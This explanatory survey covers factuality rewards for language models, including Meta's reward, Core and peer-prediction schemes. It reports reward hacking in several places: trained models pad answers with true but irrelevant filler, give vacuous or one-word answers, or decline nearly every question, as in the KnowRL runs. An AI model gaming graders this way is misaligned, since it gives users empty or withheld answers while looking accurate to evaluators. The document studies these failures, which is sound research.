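During training, the original model acts as the judge. It first writes its own answer to the question, then compares it with the answer from the model being trained and picks the better one. It is instructed not to check facts or let length influence its choice, so it covers what VeriScore misses, while VeriScore measures accuracy.

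Adding 1 to the denominator also makes the reward slightly favour longer answers among those with perfect precision, even when λ is 0. An answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5, nine true claims out of nine score 0.9, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

### How Meta trained and tested the model

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two small models in the TruthRL experiments. Another model wrote about 7,000 training questions. Llama answered 3,000 of them ten times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling four answers per question. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

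Meta tested the model on six sets of questions that call for long answers, including the biographies from FActScore. The original version of VeriScore counted the claims. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the training judge, compared each answer with the untrained model's. The trained model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, so 50% means no change in overall quality.

Varying the weights shows what each term contributes. All figures are averages over the six sets.

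| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
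| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training with the precision term alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The answers also contained more supported claims, although Chen and colleagues had warned that this kind of reward leads to less detailed answers. The 1 in the denominator may partly explain the increase in supported claims. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time.

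Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. Precision rose by almost five points, even though a bonus for extra claims would normally lower it, because a model that says more has to use facts it is less sure of. Chen and colleagues found that the model was including more general statements that were correct but less relevant. These filler claims, meaning supported claims that do not address the question, are plentiful and easy to get right, so they can raise precision and detail together. Judged only on the factual measures, this model would be the best in the table, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers almost two times out of three.

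Rewarding precision and relevance together gave the highest win rate, though precision was 1.6 points lower and there was one fewer supported claim than when rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this as their main model. Adding a small bonus for detail produced about four more supported claims and kept the win rate just above 50%. With the larger bonus, the model made 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

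They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. They chose pairs with a large difference in precision and lengths within about 10% of each other, so that the model would not simply learn to write less. The resulting model's precision was 67.8%, nearly the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Controlling for length evidently does not prevent a model from giving up quality for precision.

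### What the win rate leaves uncertain

The win rate measures general preference, so an answer can lose for reasons other than relevance, such as poor organisation. Chen and colleagues attribute the low win rates to filler based on their reading of the answers, but they give no counts. Their explanation fits the numbers well, particularly the rise in precision after they added the detail term, but a direct count of filler would be stronger evidence. The results also come from one small model, and the table has no margins of error, so a difference such as 51.8% versus 54.4% may not mean much. The next section covers an independent rerun of this reward.

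Chen and colleagues did no human validation either, citing the cost, which *FActScore* estimated at $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers would have cost $800, which seems modest for a project that used 72 high-end processors for its main training run. They acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have taught the model VeriScore's quirks. Using different models to check answers in training and testing reduces this risk, but both versions split and verify claims the same way.

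The paper's sample answers illustrate how the measures capture gains in reliability but miss vague and repeated material. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a founder, a deadly riot and a psychiatric career for the logician W. V. O. Quine. The trained model's answer was far more reliable, dropping these inventions and adding the correct address. But it gave the address twice, returned several times to the hospital's importance in psychiatric care, and remarked vaguely that "like many healthcare facilities" Bellevue had played a critical role during COVID-19.

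### How a small vote can make a difference

The relevance term worked, which is surprising because it is so small. In the main model's reward, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. Suppose an on-topic answer contains 12 claims, of which 9 are true. It scores 9/13, or 0.69, and the judge's vote raises this to 0.79. Another answer contains 30 claims, all true but mostly general, and the judge rejects it. It still scores 30/31, or 0.97. To close the gap, μ would have to be about 0.28.

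But GRPO compares only the answers that the model currently gives to the same question. These tend to resemble one another, and a model that has not yet learned to pad its answers will rarely produce 30 flawless generalities. An invented group of four answers early in training might look like this, where the last two columns give each answer's reward minus the group's average:

| Answer | True claims | Judge prefers it | Without the vote | With the vote |
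|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on topic | 8 of 11 | Yes | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| B, on topic | 9 of 12 | Yes | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| C, partly general | 12 of 15 | No | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| D, partly general | 10 of 13 | No | +0.01 | −0.04 |

Training makes answers with positive values more likely. Without the vote, it reinforces C and D, so the model enters the next round slightly more likely to give generalities. Adding the vote flips every sign, so training reinforces A and B instead. The vote only has to outweigh the small differences within a group, and if it does so from the start, the model may never produce the 30-claim answer.

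Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the last row of their table. Assuming natural logarithms, going from 9 to 30 supported claims adds 0.01 to the reward when λ is 0.01 and 0.11 when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.1, the detail bonus alone can outweigh the judge's vote, and the win rate fell back below 50% in this setting. The larger bonus also encourages guessing. When λ is 0, a model with 20 supported claims out of 30 gains from adding another claim if that claim is more than 65% likely to be true. When λ is 0.1, the threshold falls to 56%.

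The vote has no effect on the comparison if the judge accepts all four answers or rejects all four, because every reward then changes by the same amount. This could happen with the question about Leon Wildes if the model has learned so little about him that all four sampled answers discuss immigration law instead.

### Paying for claims or for approval separately

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same conflict in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They used the kind of strict marking that Kalai and colleagues suggested for biographies. A long answer earned 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. A judge model could deduct up to 0.2 for lack of detail and another 0.2 for formatting errors.

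A deduction of 0.2 is a weak deterrent. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, an answer with 4 claims is free of errors 81% of the time and one with 12 claims 54% of the time, so the longer answer loses more reward on average than even the richest detail could add. The trained models did write less. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0 on biographies and from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact, a set Meta also used.

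However, fewer claims did not always mean less correct information. In the biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, so the average number of correct claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, even though the model had learned to refuse roughly 30% of these requests. Shorter answers lost correct information mostly on questions the model already handled well. On LongFact, where the model had already been 89.9% accurate, the number of correct claims fell from about 20 to 14.

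Wang and colleagues regard overly brief and evasive answers as reward hacking, and they tested two other rewards to prevent them. One was a win rate, for which they told a judge to compare each answer with the original model's and choose the more informative one, regardless of accuracy. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect that the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones despite its instructions.

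The other reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. The model trained with this reward wrote more, but had the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-answer tests. One likely reason is that the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Meta's detail term counts only supported claims, so it doesn't reward falsehoods, but adding filler becomes the easiest way to earn the bonus.

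The two projects' findings about judges are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In Meta's experiment, too, adding the judge's vote did not increase the number of supported claims, which fell slightly from 30.0 to 29.0, though the win rate improved. A judge's preference seems to help keep answers relevant, but developers who want more detail will have to reward it separately.

### When the claims themselves become vague

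Counting claims also doesn't measure changes in what each claim contains. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that uses no reward. A model writes ten answers to each request, and software splits them into atomic claims. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity to predict which claims are true. The researchers delete the other claims, have another model merge the remaining ones into a paragraph, and fine-tune the first model on the result.

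For biographies by Mistral-7B, another small open model, the share of supported claims rose from 29.6% to 76.6%. The average number of claims fell from 63.1 to 10.5, and the model declined 29.3% of the requests. Much of the improvement depended little on selecting true claims. When the researchers kept the same number of claims but chose them at random, the trained model still reached 53.4%, achieving about half of the total gain.

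Two people then rated 100 of the new biographies for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy. The average was 0.95, or 1.145 without the 17 refusals. Both raters gave the top score to 37%. The biographies that scored 0 included "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence" and "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." If the facts are right, both count as answers with supported claims, even though they tell the reader nothing useful.

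The filter appears to be partly responsible. The researchers compared this internal filter with one that kept claims supported by a Wikipedia article. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, claims that passed only the internal filter included "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books". Those that passed only the Wikipedia filter included his professorship at the University of Halle. Across all the models and subjects tested, claims that only the internal filter accepted were shorter on average, which makes sense if it keeps what the model is most sure of. The researchers point out that vagueness can be a reasonable alternative to refusing, since an incomplete answer may still help. That is fair for "Max Schreck began his career in the theater", which scored 1, but not for the statement that Wentzel was born, which is no help to a reader.

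### Letting the user choose

The right balance between accuracy and detail depends on the reader, so *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets users set it by asking for, say, 90% of the claims in an answer to be correct.

To create training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies and GPT-4 split them into facts. Mistral-7B then estimated how likely each fact was to be true. The researchers removed facts, least likely first, until the rest met the target, and GPT-4 merged those into a new biography. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 examples for fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model's answers about 183 other people met the target.

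| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no target in the request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Untrained, target in the request | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained, target in the request | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model to be more accurate didn't help. The trained model's average accuracy rose with the target, but it still missed the target more than three times out of four, so a lawyer who asked for complete accuracy would usually get at least one error. At the same level of accuracy, the trained model included somewhat more facts than the untrained one, though Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is not large.

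Their measure of informativeness is also weak. They introduce it as the amount of supported content relative to an answer's length, but in their evaluation they define it as the total number of facts, "whether correct or not". By that definition, a false date counts as much as a true one, and a trivial fact such as "Gregor Wentzel was born" counts as much as either.

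## True but beside the point: measuring and discounting filler claims

Chen and colleagues at Meta blamed filler for their model's low win rates but did not count it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) counted it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, after retraining a model with Meta's reward and four other rewards. They found filler in about two fifths of the long answers and showed that Meta's reward favours it. But the untrained model wrote about as much filler as the trained ones, so the experiment is better evidence of what the rewards favour than of what models learn from them.

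### Five rewards for factual accuracy

The five methods reward different things:

- **FLAME.** Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, reward the share of an answer's claims that are correct, but only for requests that call for facts. They train on pairs of answers and discard a pair if one answer is much more helpful than the other.
- **FactAlign.** Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, mark an answer as desirable if its F1, the combination of precision and recall, exceeds the model's own average. They also mark individual sentences.
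- **KnowRL.** Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, give 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They add up to 1 point for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge source supports, and add or subtract 1 for the format.
- **FactGRPO.** This is Amatya and colleagues' name for the Meta reward, which combines precision, detail and relevance.
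- **FAITH.** Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give 1 point for a correct short answer, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the model seems to know the answer.

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method as closely as they could from its developers' description. None of the published results held up in full. Their 70-billion-parameter FLAME model wrote biographies that were 2.6 points more precise than those of a model with ordinary preference training, compared with a published gain of 5.6 points. Even the smaller gain arose mainly because ordinary preference training had made the model less accurate. FLAME was only 0.3 points ahead of a model that had received just ordinary fine-tuning. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinary preference-trained model 37.7% of the time, well below the published 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their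 own reward models for the unreleased originals, which may explain part of the shortfall.

FactAlign did better. The model Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 F1 points higher than its starting model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose data included in the original training mix, F1 fell by 2.6 points.

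### The common test

The five papers used different models, questions and measures, so their results are not comparable. Amatya and colleagues therefore applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Meta's experiments, and gave all the resulting models the same four tests:

- 495 requests for biographies, from FActScore.
- 253 general requests that call for facts, which they call Alpaca-Fact.
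- 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions.
- All 817 questions from TruthfulQA.

VeriScore counted the supported claims in the long answers, and GPT-4o graded the short ones.

No method clearly beat the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies and both after Amatya and colleagues had discounted irrelevant claims. One was an improvement in FAITH's precision, which came from answers about three words long. The other was a 1.7-point rise in FactGRPO's F1, which stops being significant when K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall, is raised from 20 to 23.

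### How much of the answers was filler

To measure filler, Amatya and colleagues had a language model decide whether each claim was relevant to the request. The filler columns below give the average number of supported but irrelevant claims per answer.

| Model | Biographies: precision | After relevance filter | Filler claims | General requests: precision | After relevance filter | Filler claims |
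|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 1.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.9 | 62.1% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 1.3 | 59.8% | 48.4% | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 1.3 | 58.2% | 47.1% | 3.9 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 1.1 | 62.4% | 47.1% | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.0 | 10.1% | 9.7% | 0.0 |

For every method that answered at length, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one filler claim. Discounting irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests.

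The filler often replaced an answer the model did not have. When Amatya and colleagues asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said that it might have no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term of Meta's reward, though the average precision of FactGRPO's biographies was only 34%. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced an account of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84. A request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced a biography of the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. All three answers received zero from the relevance vote, but it is worth at most 0.1, too little to offset these scores.

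These examples come from a first run in which Amatya and colleagues left the relevance vote out of training. They then repeated the run with the full reward and found no measurable difference. In both runs, biographies with more filler tended to earn a higher reward.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. They have good evidence that the reward favours filler, but not that training taught the model to write it. The untrained model wrote the most filler per biography, and 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, which was at the bottom of the range. On general requests, FactGRPO did write the most filler and had the largest fall in precision. But it wrote 0.4 more filler claims per answer than the untrained model, a difference that could easily be noise.

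### Why the models changed so little

The most likely reason for these small differences is that the rewards had little time to affect the model. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and its average reward barely changed. They trained only small adapters, which are weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, whereas Meta trained the whole model. They also trained each method only once, so nobody knows how much results would vary between runs.

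Most methods begin with a round of fine-tuning on example answers, and this accounted for nearly all of the change. The reward stage changed accuracy on short questions by less than one point, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three. The model trained with FLAME scored lower on FLAME's reward than the untrained model did. If training has not raised the reward, we can learn little from the result about the effects of optimizing that reward. Meta's full-length run raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the new study neither confirms nor refutes this.

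The FLAME rerun in the common test also departed from the original method by taking its training examples from Llama-2 70B and from people. FLAME trains a model on its own answers to factual requests, which Lin and colleagues consider essential because they found that a model becomes less accurate when it trains on facts it does not already know. In their pilot study, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies with 37.9% precision after fine-tuning on its own output, but only 35.7% after fine-tuning on more accurate biographies that it had written with the help of retrieved documents.

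Two of the four authors work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company with a commercial interest in whether models still need outside checks. The team released its code, data and trained models, so others can verify the results.

### How reliable is the relevance filter?

Two authors labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, the relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. They had been instructed to call a claim irrelevant when in doubt, which would have made the filter look better. The measured falls in precision are therefore upper bounds, and the real ones may be little more than half as large.

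VeriScore itself erred in a similar direction. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. It also credited items that were not claims, such as a song title on its own, and counted near-duplicates separately. For example, one biography by the FactAlign model received credit twice for stating that its subject was a community leader.

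The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that answered at length. FactGRPO had scored slightly below the untrained model with web search, but scored significantly above it with Wikipedia. This may be because FactGRPO's biographies contained less filler. An article about Diego Suarez does not support general statements about gardens, so checking against it automatically discounts some filler. But the article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and many of the rest were probably true and relevant.

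### Refusals and one-word answers

The short questions produced larger differences, mostly for the worse.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | Declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 36.8% |
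| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 2.9% |

FactGRPO and FAITH gave the most correct answers on SimpleQA because they attempted far more questions. Their wrong answers also increased, from 15.4% for the untrained model to 53.4% for FactGRPO and 95.1% for FAITH. Higher accuracy on attempted questions can be misleading too. FLAME's rose from 18.1% to 21.5% only because it declined more questions, and it answered slightly fewer correctly overall.

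KnowRL's reward can train a model to decline almost every question. Ignoring the points for format and reasoning, it favours declining whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds, which for a small model is true of nearly all SimpleQA questions. Amatya and colleagues ran KnowRL training five times on the kind of model its developers had used. By the end of four runs, the model was declining 97% to 100% of questions. Three of these runs had skipped the initial fine-tuning, and two had used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the one in the paper. The fifth run included the fine-tuning and used the paper's learning rate, and its refusals stayed at about 0.2%. The effect of the reward on refusals thus depended on the starting point and the size of the updates.

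The model that KnowRL's developers released declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2%. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure excludes the questions it declined. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Ren and colleagues' own results also suggest this. In their test of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 300 SimpleQA questions, training cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%, while the number of correct answers stayed at five. They present checking the facts in the model's reasoning as their main contribution, but it did little to reduce errors. Adding the fact reward to a reward for format raised wrong answers from 74.0% to 80.7%. Adding a reward for correct answers and refusals instead cut them to 60.7%, and using all three rewards cut them to 57.7%. The fact reward may have helped elsewhere,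 since the model trained with the fact and format rewards did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. But a chain of reasoning can consist of true statements that do not lead to the answer.

FAITH is meant to train a model to answer the questions it can get right and decline the rest. It samples six answers to each training question, classifies the question as known if any of them is right, and checks whether all six mean the same thing. The resulting category determines a bonus between −2 and +2. As printed, the formula makes the bonus depend only on the question, so every possible answer to that question receives the same bonus. The bonus therefore cannot make declining more attractive than guessing, and a refusal earns no point for correctness because it does not match the reference answer. This may be why the rebuilt FAITH model almost never declined on FAITH's own four question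 sets, even though the system classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown.

FAITH's one-word answers came from its training examples. When Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on short reference answers, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3, and it stayed at 3 after they applied the reward. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so biographies are a harsh test of their method. FAITH still had the highest precision of all the models on biographies, with only 0.4 supported claims per answer. On general requests, most of its answers contained no checkable claim. Amatya and colleagues scored these as zero, which gave FAITH a precision of 10.1%. Leaving them out would have raised it to 78.1%, well above every other model's score in the table.

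### How Core discounts obvious and repeated claims

Relevance filtering does not remove a claim like "Diego Suarez was a person" from a biography of Diego Suarez, because the claim is about the right subject. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that such claims easily inflate factual precision. They asked ChatGPT for something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. ChatGPT replied that he was a professional football player, was part of a football squad and played in a football league. This reply scored at least as high on precision as an ordinary biography.

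Their remedy, Core, is a program that selects which claims to count. It runs after a language model has split an answer into claims and before another model checks them against evidence. It has four steps:

1. **Check the splitting.** Core tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, because the splitting model sometimes invents claims. A minimum share of the selected claims must pass.
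2. **Find overlaps.** A small language model compares every pair of claims and decides whether either one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. "She was a bridge engineer" entails "She was an engineer". Core never selects both members of such a pair.
3. **Weight the claims.** The user supplies a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person", "X exists" and "X is famous". Another small model estimates how probable each claim is given each statement on the list. The claim's weight is its surprisal, using the statement that makes it most probable. Core then subtracts a small constant, so a claim that follows from the list ends up with a negative weight.
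4. **Select a subset.** An optimisation program finds the compatible set of claims with the largest total weight.

The usual fact-checker then examines only the selected claims, and the score is the share that it supports.

Suppose a model writes about Vera Holm, an invented engineer, and its answer contains nine claims. The weights here are also invented.

| Claim | True? | Weight | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
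| "She is a person", in five different wordings | Yes | Just below 0 bits each | No |
| She was an engineer | Yes | 7 bits | No |
| She was a bridge engineer | Yes | 11 bits | Yes |
| She was born in 1902 | No | 6 bits | Yes |
| She died in Oslo | No | 10 bits | Yes |

Ordinary precision is 7 out of 9, or 78%. The five restatements entail one another, so Core could select at most one, and it selects none because a negative weight would lower the total. Core also drops "She was an engineer" because it overlaps with the more specific claim, which has a larger weight. One of the three remaining claims is true, so the score is 33%. Adding five more restatements would raise ordinary precision to 86% but leave the score with Core at 33%.

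The weights also determine whether Core counts a compound claim or its parts. Core selects the compound claim when its probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails. A splitting model might extract the whole statement along with "it landed heads" and "it landed tails". If Core counted only the two halves, a model could guarantee 50% precision by naming both outcomes. Core instead selects the compound claim, which is impossible, so the answer scores zero.

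### Testing Core against worthless text

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write worthless biographies. One version of each model stated the obvious, with sentences like "Adil Rami can move", and another repeated one easy fact in many wordings.

| Biographies | Ordinary precision | Precision with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
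| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 stating the obvious scored far higher on ordinary precision than Mistral answering normally, but Core reversed the ranking. The version of GPT-2 that repeated itself scored poorly even without Core, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating it can help.

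Jiang and colleagues also took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended sentences from the worthless biographies. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences raised the corrupted biographies' ordinary score above the originals'. With Core, the corrupted versions never scored higher than the originals.

Core also worked on other subjects, but it sometimes lowered the scores of normal answers. On medical questions, precision fell from 83.4% to 71.3% for normal answers and from 83.6% to 4.2% for obvious ones. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the normal answers scored lower because they contained many obvious or repeated claims or because Core discarded useful ones.

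### Core as a training reward

Jiang and colleagues propose Core as a way to score finished answers, but did not train a model to maximise it. None of the five rewards in the reproduction weights claims by informativeness either, and Amatya and colleagues list rewards that credit only relevant, supported claims as future work. How well Core would work as a reward is therefore an open question. It was tested on models that had learned to exploit ordinary precision, but a model trained to maximise Core could learn to exploit Core's own weaknesses.

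One weakness is that the weights affect which claims Core selects but not how much each one counts. "Raumer published books", a vague claim from the biographies discussed earlier, does not follow from "X is a person" or anything else on the list. Unless the answer also contained a more specific claim about his books, Core would select it and count it as much as an exact date. A longer list would catch more of these claims, but a person or a language model would have to write one for each subject. Core's score is also still a share, so an answer with just one informative, supported claim gets 100%. A reward based on Core would need a separate term for detail, like the one in Meta's.

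Rare facts are a bigger problem, because surprisal doesn't measure relevance. If the answer about Vera Holm also gave the exact number of rivets in her bridge, that claim might have a surprisal of 16 bits, more than any other. It wouldn't overlap with any other claim, so Core would select it, and the score would rise from 33% to 50%.

Jiang and colleagues offer an optional correction, in which a language model judges whether the sentence behind each claim is relevant, and claims from irrelevant sentences get zero weight. This could remove the claims about rivets, but it relies on the same kind of judgement as Amatya and colleagues' filter, which was wrong about nearly half of the claims it removed. In a training reward, errors at that rate would also discourage many details that the reader wanted.

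## Rewards without an answer key: peer prediction

The rewards in the previous sections check statements against something already known, such as a reference answer or a Wikipedia article. Nobody has a reference answer for whether a restaurant is pleasant or a research paper is sound. For such questions, peer prediction gives a report a higher reward if it helps predict what someone else will report about the same thing. Economists devised the method for human raters, and researchers have since applied it to language models. In principle, it gives no reward for many trivial truths. "The restaurant serves food" is true of every restaurant, so it doesn't help predict what the next customer will write about this one.

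### Paying for agreement or for information

The simplest scheme rewards two raters whenever they agree. Suppose they answer many yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both are honest, they are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If both always say "yes", they agree on 100%, so the scheme gives the highest reward to answers that contain no information about the questions.

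Paying for mutual information removes this incentive. Mutual information is the average amount by which one report reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often a pair of reports occurs, and p(x)p(y) is how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. Each honest rater says "yes" half the time, so if their reports were unrelated, each of the four possible pairs would occur 25% of the time. "Yes, yes" and "no, no" actually occur 34% of the time each, and the two kinds of disagreement 16% each. The logarithm of the ratio of p(x,y) to p(x)p(y) is 0.444 for an agreement and −0.644 for a disagreement, so the average is 0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644, or about 0.10 bits. If both raters always say "yes", p(x,y) and p(x)p(y) are both 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the raters earn nothing.

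| What the raters do | Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 0 bits |
| One is honest, the other flips a coin on half the questions | 59% | 0.02 bits |
| Both say the opposite of what they believe | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| Both say "yes" if the question has an even number of words | 100% | 1 bit |

The last row assumes that half of the questions have an even number of words. Mutual information penalises laziness heavily, but it can't distinguish honest raters from raters who both reverse their answers. It also gives raters who count words ten times the reward it gives honest ones.

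### What the theorems guarantee

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction for product reviews. In its example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A displeased buyer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased, so paying her for agreeing with the next buyer would encourage her to lie.

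Their system instead uses her report to forecast the next buyer's report, and pays her the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually says. If she truthfully reports that she is displeased, the system forecasts a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased, and her expected score is −0.69. If she claims to be pleased, the forecast rises to 71% and her expected score falls to −0.75. (A constant added to every payment can make them positive.)

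Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rater who expects the others to be honest will earn less on average by lying. The proof assumes that the raters and the system share the same beliefs about how common good products are and how buyers respond to them. It also assumes that different experiences lead to different forecasts, and that raters care only about their average payment. Multiplying all payments by a constant can then compensate raters for the effort of forming an opinion.

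However, the example also has an uninformative equilibrium. If every buyer always claims to be pleased, each one scores −0.34, the logarithm of 0.71. A buyer who switched to "displeased" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to change. Honest buyers average about −0.63, so trivial reports score higher here than honest ones.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) does not require knowing anyone's beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and forecasts how many others will give each possible answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted, and accurate forecasts are rewarded separately. With the 80% raters, when the truth is "yes", 80% of them say so, but the whole group's average forecast for "yes" (a geometric mean) is only about 58%. "Yes" therefore scores 0.45 bits and "no" scores -0.90. If everyone always said "yes" and forecast that everyone would,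 the answer would be exactly as common as predicted and would score zero.

According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016), Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that its total expected payments are at least as high as those of any other equilibrium. His proof assumes infinitely many respondents who start with the same beliefs. Several later versions of his mechanism work with small groups, but their designers did not analyse the dishonest equilibria.

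Kong and Schoenebeck generalise these schemes by paying each rater for the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. They rely on a theorem that processing a signal, even at random, can never increase its mutual information with something else. When raters answer a very large number of similar questions, honesty maximises a rater's expected payment whatever the others do, and the system needs no prior knowledge. An uninformative equilibrium still exists, because a rater whose peers always say "yes" earns zero however she answers. But raters earn less in it than by being honest, so they have no reason to coordinate on it.

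Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful scheme without prior knowledge can pay honest raters strictly more than raters who consistently relabel their answers, for example by swapping "true" and "false". A few questions with known answers would reveal the relabelling.

The theorem doesn't cover the word-counting raters. It assumes that a rater's strategy is a rule for turning a private impression into a report, and that all the questions are alike. Real raters can also see the wording of each question, and a report based on the wording can carry more mutual information than an honest answer. Language models trained on similar text share many features that they could use in this way.

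### Scoring reviews with GEM

Written reviews almost never repeat word for word, so nobody can estimate mutual information by counting pairs. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate it, with a measure called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). The model calculates the probability of one review of a paper, word by word, with and without another review of the same paper in its prompt. The score of the review in the prompt is the difference between the two log probabilities. The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews.

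Two reviews can be similar for reasons unrelated to judgement. GEM reduces the influence of style by having a language model first summarise both reviews in standard wording. A variant, GEM-S, also includes the paper's abstract in both calculations. A review then earns little for repeating the abstract, because the model could already use the abstract to predict the other review.

Xu and colleagues compared these scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The correlation was 0.30 without either correction, 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. When GPT-4o graded the reviews directly, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.54.

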